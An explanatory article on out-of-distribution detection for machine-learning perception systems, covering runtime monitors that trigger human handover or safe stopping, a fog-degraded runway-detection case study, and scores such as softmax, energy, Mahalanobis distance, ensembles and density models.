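# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs to trigger human handover or safe stopping

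## How an unfamiliar input leads to a handover or a stop

Out-of-distribution detection is the recognition of inputs that differ from a model's training data. A model learns from examples, so its measured accuracy holds only for inputs that resemble them. It still returns an output for any other input, often a wrong answer with high confidence. If a machine such as a car, surgical robot or aircraft acts on these outputs, its designers can add a monitor, a second program that runs alongside the model and scores how unfamiliar each input is. When the score crosses a limit, the monitor hands control to a person or switches the machine to a simpler behaviour.

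### A landing camera in fog

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, used a camera-based landing aid from the company Daedalean as a worked example in its concept paper on machine learning. A neural network finds the runway in each image, and other software calculates the aircraft's position from where the runway appears. EASA classed the system as "human augmentation", its lowest level, in which the software gathers and analyses information and leaves the decisions to the pilot. The concept paper is non-binding guidance. A formal proposal on trustworthy AI followed on 10 November 2025 (Czech Civil Aviation Authority, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025).

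In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built a research version and tested it in artificial fog. They trained a small runway detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways. Their written operating conditions required clear daylight and excluded fog and rain.

Suppose a fog bank drifts across the approach. The camera produces a pale, low-contrast image, and the network outputs a box around the supposed runway and a confidence value. Separately, a detector scores how unfamiliar the image is. Dario and colleagues computed four properties of each image: brightness, colour saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. During development, they computed the same properties for every training image, fitted a probability curve to each property, and set thresholds to mark off the extreme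 ends, for instance the outermost 1%. If any property of a new image falls beyond its threshold, the monitor raises an alarm and rejects the image.

The experiment ends when the system rejects an image, but in an aircraft the system would also have to respond to the alarm. It could drop the frame and wait for the next. It could fall back on satellite navigation or a radio landing aid, alert the pilots and give them control, or break off the approach and climb. A driverless car can also pull over and reach a minimal risk condition, the stable stopped state in which it waits for help. An aircraft in flight has no such state, so its fallback has to keep it flying.

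The score can come from the model's output instead of the image. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025), the network attaches an uncertainty estimate to the runway points it locates, and a consistency check adapted from satellite navigation then rejects faulty outputs. The remaining steps are the same. The system compares the score with a threshold and chooses an action, and then a fallback or a human takes over.

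### Kinds of unfamiliar input

For a model trained on clear-day images, other images from the same distribution are in-distribution (ID), and images from a different distribution, such as foggy ones, are out-of-distribution (OOD).

Fog is a covariate shift because it changes how the images look but not the rule for labelling them, so the correct box is in the same place as on a clear day. In symbols, p(x) changes while p(y|x) does not, where *x* is the input and *y* is the correct label. A truck standing on the runway would be a semantic shift, because the network has learned only one class, "runway", and has no label for a truck however sharp the image is.

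Authors use these terms differently. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, call an unknown class "novelty" and reserve "semantic shift" for known objects with unfamiliar attributes, such as pedestrians in winter coats when the detector was trained on summer data. The type of unfamiliar input matters in practice because it limits what a fallback can do. A backup sensor may supply what is missing when a camera fault has degraded the image. But if the object belongs to none of the model's classes, Ferreira and colleagues advise against any recovery that relies on a better estimate from the same model.

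OOD inputs also differ in how far they lie from the training data. An image of a runway in thin mist is near-OOD, while one whitened by dense fog is far-OOD. Near-OOD inputs are harder to detect and can still be harmful. Dario and colleagues' detector flagged 19% of the test images before they added any fog, 40% in light fog, 79% in medium fog and 95% in heavy fog.

### False alarms, misses and AUROC

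A detector only produces a score. Adding a threshold and an action turns it into a monitor, which can make two kinds of mistake. A false alarm occurs when it rejects an image that the network handled correctly, and a miss occurs when it accepts an image that the network got wrong. Dario and colleagues counted an image as wrong if the network failed to detect the runway or drew a box whose overlap with the true box was less than 70% of the area the two boxes covered together. The figures below are shares of the 2,212 test images at each level of fog, for the detector based on the four image properties.

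| Test images | Network wrong | Wrong and flagged | Wrong and missed | Right but flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fog added | 20.2% | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Light fog | 24.2% | 8.9% | 15.3% | 31.1% |
| Medium fog | 26.1% | 19.9% | 6.2% | 58.7% |
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 28.1% | 1.2% | 66.6% |

In heavy fog, the monitor flagged about 96% of the images that the network got wrong, but also about 94% of those it got right. In light fog, it flagged the images the network got right slightly more often than those it got wrong, 41% against 37%. The monitor was therefore good at recognising fog but almost no help in identifying which foggy images the network got wrong. Other monitors are designed to detect those errors directly.

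Dario and colleagues defend the high rejection rate by arguing that such conditions are rare in practice. That is reasonable for an airport that seldom has fog, but it doesn't justify wrongly rejecting 15% of images when there was no fog. They conclude that availability with their monitors is still too low for safety-critical use.

Researchers often evaluate detectors without choosing a threshold and report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores as more unfamiliar than a randomly chosen ID input. Suppose three clear (ID) images score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and three foggy (OOD) images score 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. There are nine pairs of one clear and one foggy image, and the foggy image has the higher score in eight of them, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 89%. Scores assigned at random would give an AUROC of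 50% on average.

This measure shows how well a detector separates fog from clear air. It doesn't measure whether the network coped with the fog, so a detector can score close to 100% even if the network was coping during most of its alarms. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a review from the University of York, that keeping misses low matters more than a high AUROC in a safety-critical application. They add that too many false alarms slow the system down and make operators distrust it.

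### Three regions where a model can fail

The York review distinguishes the places where problems can arise, starting from everything the system could encounter. The operational design domain (ODD) is the part of this in which the system is meant to work, as defined in writing. The trained model covers most of the ODD but not all of it, and the part it covers has gaps.

The first region is everything outside the ODD. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a Chinese traffic sign in front of a car developed for Europe. For the landing camera, examples are fog or an approach that is far too steep. The second region is inside the ODD, but the training data cover it poorly. It includes a rare European sign that appears in only a handful of training images, and it might include a clear-day approach to a desert runway if none of the 22 training runways had such surroundings. The third region consists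 of the holes, where the model did not learn something that was in its training set. In the traffic sign example, the training images included the sign, but the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score, and with those settings the model did not learn that sign. The landing camera would have such a hole if it kept misplacing a type of runway that was common in its training images.

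Each region needs a different fix. Outside the ODD, the operator has to keep the system away or the developer has to widen the domain. Thin coverage requires more data, and a hole requires a different model or better training. A detector that compares images with the training set will miss an input in a hole, because the input looks ordinary. The border between thin coverage and holes is not sharp, and Hodge and colleagues elsewhere attribute some holes to missing data too.

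### Written limits and learned detectors

Dario and colleagues turned part of their written ODD into a rule that a program could check. The rule used six numbers: the aircraft's distance from the runway, its vertical and lateral path angles, and its roll, pitch and yaw. For instance, the aircraft had to be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles out, with a vertical path angle between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees below the horizontal. The advantage of rules like these is that an engineer can verify them and a regulator can certify them.

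The rule did not reject the foggy images, even though the ODD explicitly excluded fog. The image data included no weather information, so the program checked only position and attitude, which fog does not change. A written limit protects the system only if a sensor measures the quantity being limited. A visibility sensor would close this gap, but no instrument measures whether the ground around a runway looks unusual.

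Ferreira and colleagues explain why the problem is general. If a factory robot must not hit anyone, engineers can write that goal as an inequality between its braking distance and the distance a laser measures to the nearest obstacle. They cannot do the same with a camera, because nobody can write "pedestrian" as a condition on raw pixels. This is why they use a trained network, and why the check on the network usually has to come from data.

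The learned image detector can also miss unfamiliar inputs, such as a photograph taken well outside the permitted approach that still shows a runway with normal brightness, colour and edges. On the test images without added fog, the position rule caught errors in 4.6% of all images and the image detector caught errors in 4.1%. Together they caught 7.4%, with only 1.3% caught by both. A third monitor, which compared the network's internal values with those from its correct detections in training, raised the total to 9.7%, a little under half of the network's errors, but with false alarms on 31% of all images.

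A training set can also include images outside the ODD. Only about 64% of the 12,212 images in the public training set that Dario and colleagues used satisfied the position rule, so they removed the rest before training. If they had kept them, a network could later have received images that resembled its training data but fell outside the ODD.

### Where the idea comes from

The earliest precursor is the reject option in pattern recognition. A program that reads handwritten digits computes a probability for each digit and passes the item to a person if the highest probability falls below a threshold. This works well for ambiguous inputs, such as a scrawl that could be a 1 or a 7, but less well for inputs that are nothing like a digit, because the model that computes the probabilities has never processed anything like them.

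Engineers who maintain machinery describe its normal operation and raise an alarm when a signal departs from it. Their methods go by names such as change detection, anomaly detection and novelty detection. Michèle Basseville published a survey of methods for detecting changes in signals and systems as early as 1988.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, cited that survey and brought the question to modern machine learning. In one of their examples, a speech recognition system trained on clean recordings does badly in noise and is often highly confident in its mistakes. They wanted a model that performs well on a new distribution, detects when it performs badly, and in those cases either acts conservatively or asks a human. They pointed out that safety checks built on trained models can fail silently when the data change. Researchers already had methods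 for computing which cautious actions keep a system safe, but as far as Amodei and colleagues knew, nobody had yet combined those methods with the detection of OOD failures.

### How the chain breaks

The alarm can be wrong, late, or followed by a bad response. It is wrong when it misses a bad output or flags a good one, and the fog results include many of both errors. Lowering the threshold reduces one error but increases the other, and no threshold eliminates both unless the score separates good outputs from bad ones.

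Late alarms are harder to find in published results, because most experiments score each image separately and don't track time. The landing camera's operating range begins 3 nautical miles from the runway, which is 77 seconds away at 140 knots, a typical approach speed for an airliner. The range ends at 0.08 nautical miles, two seconds away, where even a correct alarm leaves the pilot almost no time to act. A designer can require several suspicious frames in a row to avoid reacting to a single odd one, but this delays the alarm. More elaborate detectors also tend to take longer to run. Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers report running times, and even fewer report the worst case, which safety engineers need.

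A correct and timely alarm can still lead to a bad outcome. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* noted that it may be unclear what to ask a human, and that asking may not be possible in time-critical situations. Stopping can also be dangerous, for example when a car halts in moving traffic because of an odd but harmless object. Hodge and colleagues stress that an unfamiliar situation is not necessarily unsafe. A system that treats the two as the same will sometimes leave a situation it could have managed for one it cannot. The pilot who takes over matters as much as the detector, because a pilot who has sat through dozens of false alarms may be slow to believe a real one.

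## Scores computed from a trained classifier

An image classifier already computes most of the numbers that an out-of-distribution detector can use. For example, one monitor in the landing-camera experiment compared the network's internal values with those from its correct detections in training. Researchers have proposed dozens of scores of this kind, mostly for networks that classify photographs, and call them post-hoc because an engineer can add them to a finished network without retraining it.

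### Features, logits and softmax

A classifier passes an image through a series of layers. The penultimate layer, the last but one, outputs a list of numbers called features. ResNet-50, a widely used network, has 2,048 of them. The final layer then computes one number per class, called a logit, as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant:

ℓₖ = wₖ · h + bₖ

Here *h* is the list of features, ℓₖ is the logit for class *k*, and wₖ and bₖ are the weights and the constant that the network learned for that class. The class with the largest logit is the network's answer. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing by the total:

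pₖ = exp(ℓₖ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

If a three-class network outputs the logits (4, 1, 0), their exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1. These add up to 58.3, so the first class gets a probability of 54.6/58.3, or about 0.94.

### Maximum softmax probability

The simplest unfamiliarity score is 1 − maxₖ pₖ, where maxₖ pₖ is the classifier's largest softmax probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) treated inputs with a high score as suspicious in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. The score requires almost no extra computation because the classifier already computes the probabilities. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection".

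An unfamiliar image often matches one class strongly, although the method relies on it matching none. Because softmax uses exponentials, a lead of 3 between two logits makes one class 20 times as probable as the other. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, the network assigned the noise to a digit with an average probability of 91%. The final layer worsens the problem because logits grow in proportion to the features. If an odd input produced features twice as large, the logits (4, 1, 0) would become (8, 2, 0), ignoring the constants bₖ. The top class's probability would rise from 0.94 to above 0.99, even though the input was no more like the training data.

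The score can still work, because a detector only has to rank inputs. Real digits mostly received even higher probabilities than the noise, so the AUROC was 90%. The ranking was much worse for a network that Hendrycks and Gimpel trained to label parts of speech in Wall Street Journal articles and tested on blog posts. Its average confidence on the blog text was 93%, and the AUROC was only 61%. They describe the blog posts as unusually close to the training data, so this was a near-OOD test.

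### ODIN

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, kept the softmax score but changed both the softmax and the image. Their method, ODIN, divides every logit by a number T, the temperature, before applying softmax:

pₖ(T) = exp(ℓₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ/T)

Networks are trained with the temperature T set to 1, while Liang and colleagues tried values up to 1,000. At T = 1, the largest probability depends mainly on the gap between the two largest logits. At a very high temperature, all the classes get almost the same probability, and the small differences that remain depend on the average gap between the largest logit and the others.

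This matters when some classes resemble each other. Suppose a network knows the classes dog, cat, car and truck. It gives the logits (10, 9, 0, 0) for a photograph of a dog and (4, 1, 1, 1) for an image that fits none of the classes. At T = 1, the largest probability is 0.73 for the dog and 0.87 for the odd image, so the detector ranks them in the wrong order. The dog scores low only because dogs look a little like cats. But the largest logit exceeds the others by an average of 7 for the dog and 3 for the odd image, and at T = 1,000 the largest probabilities are 0.2513 and 0.2506. The difference is tiny, but the dog now scores higher, and a threshold between the two values separates the images.

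ODIN also adjusts the image before scoring it:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log maxₖ pₖ(T))

The gradient ∇ₓ shows which direction to change each pixel slightly to raise the largest probability. ODIN moves every pixel by a tiny amount ε in that direction and runs the network again. The logarithm of the largest probability then rises by roughly ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Liang and colleagues found that this sum tends to be larger for ID images, so the adjustment raises their probabilities more and widens the gap between ID and OOD images. If ε is too large, the approximation becomes inaccurate and detection gets worse.

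ODIN needs a backward pass to obtain the gradient and then a second forward pass, so it takes at least twice as long as classification alone. It worked well in the original tests. One network was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, ODIN reduced the share of OOD images wrongly accepted from 34.7% to 4.3% on one data set.

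However, Liang and colleagues chose T and ε using 1,000 images from the same OOD data set they then tested on. They report that it hardly mattered which OOD images they used for tuning. Others were less comfortable with this practice, since developers usually don't know what unfamiliar inputs will look like. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for comparing detectors, instead uses OOD images for tuning from classes that do not appear in the test.

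### Maximum logit and energy

Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits, and changing the temperature does not fix this. Adding the same constant to every logit multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division. The logits (4, 1, 0) and (14, 11, 10) therefore give identical probabilities at any temperature, even though the network responded much more strongly to the second image. Two later scores preserve this difference.

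*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) uses the largest logit itself, so the unfamiliarity score is −maxₖ ℓₖ. The paper focuses mainly on networks with hundreds of classes, many of them alike. Such a network may split its probability between two similar dog breeds in an ordinary photograph. The largest probability is then low because the breed is hard to determine, and a softmax detector wrongly treats the photograph as unfamiliar.

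The energy score comes from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. With the temperature at 1, it is

E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(ℓₖ)

and a higher energy marks a less familiar input. The expression after the minus sign is called log-sum-exp. In the table, the bottom row stands for an image that fits two classes equally well.

| Logits | Largest softmax probability | Largest logit | Log-sum-exp |
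|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 0) | 0.94 | 4 | 4.07 |
| (14, 11, 10) | 0.94 | 14 | 14.07 |
| (14, 14, 10) | 0.50 | 14 | 14.70 |

A softmax detector would flag the image in the bottom row first, while the other two scores, the largest logit and log-sum-exp, would flag the one in the top row first. These two tend to agree because log-sum-exp exceeds the largest logit by at most the logarithm of the number of classes. Neither adds noticeable computation.

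Liu and colleagues show how much softmax can hide with two real images, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a picture of a house number, given to a network trained on CIFAR-10. The largest probabilities were 1.0 and 0.99, but the log-sum-exp values were 11.19 and 7.11. They trace the loss to an identity:

log maxₖ pₖ = E(x) + maxₖ ℓₖ

For the logits (4, 1, 0), adding the energy to the largest logit gives −4.07 + 4 = −0.07, the logarithm of the largest softmax probability, about 0.94. A familiar image tends to have a low energy and a high largest logit, so much of the signal cancels when the two are added.

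Unfamiliar images are expected to have higher energy because training lowers the energy of the training images. Training raises the logit of the correct class and lowers the others. Log-sum-exp depends mostly on the largest logit, so it rises for these images and their energy falls. Liu and colleagues conclude that energy is aligned with the probability density of the inputs, so inputs that are rare in the training data would get high energy. Ordinary training does not guarantee this, because the loss uses softmax probabilities. Adding a constant to all the logits of an image leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss does not fix their overall level.

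Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the level is informative. In tests by Liu and colleagues on CIFAR-10, with thresholds set to accept 95% of ID images, the energy score accepted 33% of OOD images on average, compared with 51% for softmax. However, its AUROC was slightly lower than that of softmax on house numbers and photographs of textures. The largest logit helped most when there were many classes. Hendrycks and colleagues found that it raised AUROC by only 0.14 percentage points on CIFAR-10, but raised the average from 76.0% to 85.8% on Places365, which has 365 kinds of scene.

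Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, found that some logits besides the largest also carry useful information. Their method combines the largest logit with several others, and the number of others is set separately for each network. It made fewer errors than the largest logit alone on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

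### Distances between features

A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K maps 2,048 features to 1,000 logits. Many changes to the features therefore leave every logit unchanged and cannot affect a score computed from the logits alone. Methods that use the features directly avoid this loss of information. They assume that an unfamiliar image will produce features far from those of the training images, and they differ in how they measure distance.

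Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how widely the features normally vary. Before deployment, they ran the training images through the network and computed the average feature vector μₖ of each class. They also computed one covariance matrix C, which records how much the features vary around these averages and how they vary together. The score of a new image is its squared distance to the nearest class:

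minₖ (h − μₖ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μₖ)

All classes share the matrix C because there are usually too few examples per class to estimate separate matrices reliably (*Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, 2022).

A two-feature example shows how the Mahalanobis distance differs from Euclidean distance. Suppose a class's training images average (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 3 in the first feature and 0.5 in the second, and the features are uncorrelated. Image A has the features (3, 0) and image B has (0, 2). By Euclidean distance, A is further from the average, at 3 compared with 2 for B. The Mahalanobis distance here divides each deviation by that feature's standard deviation, so A is at 3/3 = 1 and B is at 2/0.5 = 4. Many training images lie as far out as A, but hardly any would have a second feature as large as B's, so B is the one to flag.

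The formula suits classes whose features form a Gaussian, the multidimensional version of a bell curve. Lee and colleagues justified this by showing that Gaussian classes with a shared covariance lead to exactly the probabilities that a softmax classifier computes. A softmax classifier can also perform well on features that are not Gaussian, though, so its good performance doesn't show that they are. Lee and colleagues did find that assigning each test image to the nearest class by Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as using the softmax classifier. But *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) ran a statistical test on the features of each class, and the test rejected the Gaussian assumption.

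At run time, the basic score requires little more than matrix arithmetic. Lee and colleagues added two steps that require more computation. One adjusts the input's pixels, as ODIN does, and the other computes distances at several layers of the network and combines them in a weighted sum. These steps account for much of the method's success. When a CIFAR-10 network was tested on images of house numbers, at a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images, the basic distance detected 55% of the OOD images, compared with 32% for the softmax score and 87% for ODIN. Adding both steps raised the distance score's detection rate to 96%. The full method needs an extra gradient computation and forward pass for every layer it uses.

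Sun and colleagues dropped the Gaussian assumption and compared each new image with individual training images. Their method scales every feature vector to length 1 and uses the distance from the new image's vector to its k-th nearest training vector as the score. They set k to 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100.

Suppose the features of the training photographs of trucks form two clusters, one for front views and one for side views. Their average lies in the empty space between the clusters, so an odd image whose features match that average has a Mahalanobis distance of zero. The neighbour method gives the same image a high score because even its nearest training images are some distance away.

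The main drawback is memory use, because the detector has to store the features of the training set, about 10 gigabytes for ImageNet. Sun and colleagues point out that approximate search methods can find neighbours within milliseconds even among billions of images. Keeping only a sample of the training images saves memory but can make the score much less accurate. *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) tested the method on a vision transformer, a newer type of network, trained on ImageNet. The AUROC was 77.8% with all the training images and 44.8%, worse than chance, with 1% of them.

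Yang and colleagues also test a newer version of the Mahalanobis score, which first scales the feature vectors to length 1, as the neighbour method does. This small change raised the average AUROC over five combinations of network and training data from 74.5% to 83.6%.

### Combining features with logits

Distance scores make little use of the classifier's class predictions, while logit scores miss any information the final layer discards. *ViM* (2022) introduced virtual-logit matching, which combines both sources of information in one score. The method relies on the observation that the features of training images vary mostly along a limited number of directions, which span the principal subspace of the feature space. An OOD image may produce features that lie partly outside this subspace.

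During development, an engineer finds the directions along which the training features vary most. The number to keep is a matter of convention. *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection* (2024) used 1,000 for networks with at least 2,048 features and 512 for those with between 768 and 2,048. For a new image, the detector removes the part of the feature vector that lies within the principal subspace. What is left is the residual *r*. The detector converts its length into a logit for an invented extra class:

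ℓ₀ = α · |r|

The constant α is the average largest logit on the training images divided by their average residual length. Without this rescaling, a small residual would have almost no effect next to the real logits. The final score is the softmax probability of the extra class:

exp(ℓ₀) / (exp(ℓ₀) + Σₖ exp(ℓₖ))

With the logits (4, 1, 0) again, the extra class gets a probability of 0.11 if the residual is short and ℓ₀ is 2. If the residual is long and ℓ₀ is 6, the probability is 0.87, although the three real logits are the same. The score ranks images by ℓ₀ + E(x), so it amounts to the energy score plus a penalty for features that lie outside the subspace. At run time it adds one projection, which takes little compute, and the detector needs to store only the subspace and a few constants.

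### Editing the activations

Another group of methods computes scores from the logits but changes the features (also called activations) first. OOD inputs sometimes produce a few very large activations, so ReAct caps every activation at a fixed limit, recomputes the logits and then applies a score such as energy.

Suppose a class's logit is the sum of three features. A familiar image with features (2, 1, 2) has a logit of 5, while an odd image with features (0, 0, 9) has a logit of 9 and so looks more familiar. Capping each feature at 3 reduces the 9 to 3, so the odd image's logit falls to 3, below the familiar image's, which stays at 5.

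ASH does nearly the opposite. For each image, it sets activations below a chosen percentile to zero and recomputes the logits from the rest. The reasoning is that the small values are mostly noise. SCALE, a later related method, also rescales the activations by an exponential factor. All these methods are fast because they repeat only the network's final layer, but they depend on how a particular type of network distributes its activations.

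ASH suits older convolutional networks, in which many activations are zero or close to it and a few stand out. Transformers spread their activations much more evenly, so deleting the smaller ones destroys useful information. In tests by Yang and colleagues, ASH reached an AUROC of 83.7% on ResNet-50 but only 36.8% on the vision transformer, where ReAct reached 81.8%. An engineer who replaced ResNet-50 with the transformer and kept ASH would have a monitor that usually ranked OOD images as more familiar than ID ones.

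Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic (2024) tried to fix this dependence in *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Djurisic and Liu had previously worked on ASH. The newer method rescales the network's logits, leaves the network intact and needs no access to the training data. They report strong results across a variety of architectures.

Yang and colleagues addressed the same problem with a different score, also called CORE, which splits the feature vector into two parts. One part lies along the predicted class's weights and determines that class's logit. The other is perpendicular to those weights, so it doesn't affect the logit. They found that within each class, the second part tends to point in a characteristic direction for ID images, but its direction is much less consistent for OOD images. CORE measures how well the direction of a new image's second part matches the usual one for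 its predicted class, then puts this measure and log-sum-exp on a common scale and adds them. ViM, by comparison, uses only the length of its residual and ignores which class the network predicted.

CORE needs only two extra products of vectors per image and about 8 megabytes of storage for ImageNet. Around 13 training images per class were enough to estimate the usual directions. CORE had the highest average AUROC of the 17 scores compared, at 84.9%, slightly ahead of the length-scaled Mahalanobis score. It also had the highest AUROC on some near-OOD sets, but it did less well when the OOD images were extremely close in meaning to the training classes. When Yang and colleagues showed CIFAR-10 images to a network trained on CIFAR-100, CORE reached 77.4% and energy alone reached 79.2%.

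They argue that the two halves of the score fail almost independently because they come from perpendicular parts of the features. But perpendicular vectors can still yield correlated scores, and the correlations they measured were 0.30 and 0.40. The two signals do complement each other, but when one fails to detect an input, the other is somewhat more likely to fail too.

### Disagreement between several networks

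All these scores come from a single network, which can be wrong with high confidence. Engineers can instead train an ensemble, a group of networks (often about five) that learn the same task from different random starting points, and use the extent of their disagreement as the score. The networks learn to give similar answers on familiar inputs, but their answers on unfamiliar inputs can diverge because the training data do not determine them.

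Disagreement also separates two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, where the input itself is ambiguous, like a scrawl that could be a 1 or a 7. Collecting more examples does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the model. It arises when there were too few training examples of that kind to determine the right answer, so more of them would help.

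The usual way to measure the two is through entropy, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely:

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

The entropy of the networks' averaged prediction gives the total uncertainty. The average of their individual entropies estimates the part due to noise in the data. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the disagreement, which estimates the uncertainty about the model:

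disagreement = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

Suppose two networks classify images as 1 or 7. For the scrawl, both give the probabilities (0.5, 0.5). The total uncertainty and each network's own entropy are both 1 bit, so the disagreement is zero. For a symbol that is not a digit, one network gives (0.9, 0.1) and the other gives (0.1, 0.9). Their average is again (0.5, 0.5), so the total is still 1 bit, but each network's own entropy is only 0.47 bits, which leaves 0.53 bits of disagreement. A single network that output (0.5, 0.5) could not distinguish the two cases.

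The disagreement between the networks is the relevant score for detecting unfamiliar inputs. A system that hands uncertain decisions to a person may do better with the total uncertainty, since it should probably hand over the scrawl too. Neither score helps if the networks all make the same mistake. They usually share their training data and often their design, and if they all assign 99% probability to a patch of noise being an 8, the disagreement is close to zero.

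An ensemble of five networks takes five times the training of a single network and five times the computation for each input. Monte Carlo dropout is a substitute that needs only one trained network. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step, so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any one of them. Engineers normally turn it off after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and runs the same input through the network perhaps 20 times, with different units missing each time. The detector then computes the disagreement among the 20 outputs as it would for an ensemble.

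Running one network 20 times with dropout, which switches off a different random set of units each time, takes less training and storage than an ensemble of five networks, but 20 full passes take more computation. If dropout acts only on the last few layers, the system can run the earlier ones once and repeat just the rest. The 20 versions also share most of their weights, so they tend to make similar mistakes. How much they disagree depends partly on the fraction of units the developers chose to switch off.

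## Detectors that model the inputs or learn from outliers

A score computed from a classifier cannot detect unusual features that the classifier has learned to ignore. One remedy is to train a separate model of the inputs, which needs no labels. Another is to use outside data, either as examples of unfamiliar inputs or through a model pretrained on a much wider range of images.

### Density models

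A density model estimates p(x), which is high where training data are concentrated and low where they are sparse. The detector uses −log p(x) as its unfamiliarity score. Christopher Bishop proposed this kind of check for neural networks in 1994.

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, far too many to estimate a density by counting similar images. A normalizing flow instead learns a reversible function *f* that turns each training image into a list *z* of the same length. Training shapes *f* so that these lists look like draws from a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every dimension. The density of an image then follows from the change-of-variables formula:

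log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The first term is the log density of *z* under the normal distribution, and the second corrects for how much *f* stretches the space around *x*. Suppose *f* doubles a single number, so x = 0.5 becomes z = 1. The normal density at 1 is 0.242. The *x* values occupy half the width of the *z* values, so the density at *x* is twice as high, 0.484.

PixelCNN, an autoregressive model, computes an image's log density, log p(x), by predicting each pixel value from the ones before it and adding up the log probabilities it gave to the actual values. A variational autoencoder (VAE) gives only a lower bound on log p(x).

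### The likelihood paradox

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They measured likelihood, the density that the model assigns to an image, in bits per dimension. This is −log₂ p(x) divided by the image's 3,072 dimensions, so a lower number means a more likely image. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46, while photographs of house numbers, which the model had never been trained on, averaged 2.39. That is a difference of about 3,300 bits per image in favour of the house numbers.

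A monitor that flagged low likelihoods would therefore reject the familiar photographs first. PixelCNN and a VAE showed the same reversal, and so did Glow when it was trained on images of clothing and tested on handwritten digits. Averaging five flows made almost no difference. The effect runs in only one direction, since a flow trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10.

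Nalisnick and colleagues trace the reversal to how much pixel values vary. Images of house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but less variation, so they "sit inside" the CIFAR-10 distribution. For a restricted kind of flow, an approximate calculation predicted the reversal whatever values the model had learned. Making photographs greyer raised their likelihood, and images of a single uniform colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.59 bits per dimension.

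A more general condition appears in Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, who build on earlier work by Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem. Let P be the training distribution, Q an unfamiliar one and M the model. Then

mean log-likelihood on P − mean log-likelihood on Q = H(Q) − H(P) + KL(Q‖M) − KL(P‖M)

H is entropy, here roughly how varied the images are. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model matches a distribution exactly and positive otherwise. Even with a perfect model, for which KL(P‖M) = 0, the left side is negative if H(P) exceeds H(Q) by more than KL(Q‖M). *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) attributed the paradox to models that fit the data badly. A bad fit may well make the paradox worse, but the formula shows that the paradox can occur without one.

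### Density and typicality

A model can give its highest density to images it would never generate. A standard normal distribution in 1,000 dimensions shows how. Its density is highest at the origin, but a random sample's squared distance from the origin is the sum of 1,000 squared coordinates that average 1 each. That sum is about 1,000, so the distance is about √1,000, or 31.6. Nearly all samples lie between 29.6 and 33.6 from the origin.

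The log density falls by half the squared distance from the origin, so at 31.6 it is 500 lower than at the origin. The density at the origin is e⁵⁰⁰ times higher, but there is so little volume nearby that samples practically never land there. Nearly all of them lie in a thin shell called the typical set. Samples from an unfamiliar distribution with the same centre and half the standard deviation lie about 15.8 from the origin, well inside the shell, and their log density is about 375 higher than that of ordinary samples. A detector that looks only for low density misses all of them.

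Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore flag likelihoods that are unusual in either direction. Their test takes a batch of M inputs and raises an alarm if

| (1/M) Σ −log p(xₘ) − H | > ε

Here H is the average of −log p(x) on the training set. The method sets ε by drawing many batches of the same size from held-out ID data and measuring how far their averages stray from H by chance.

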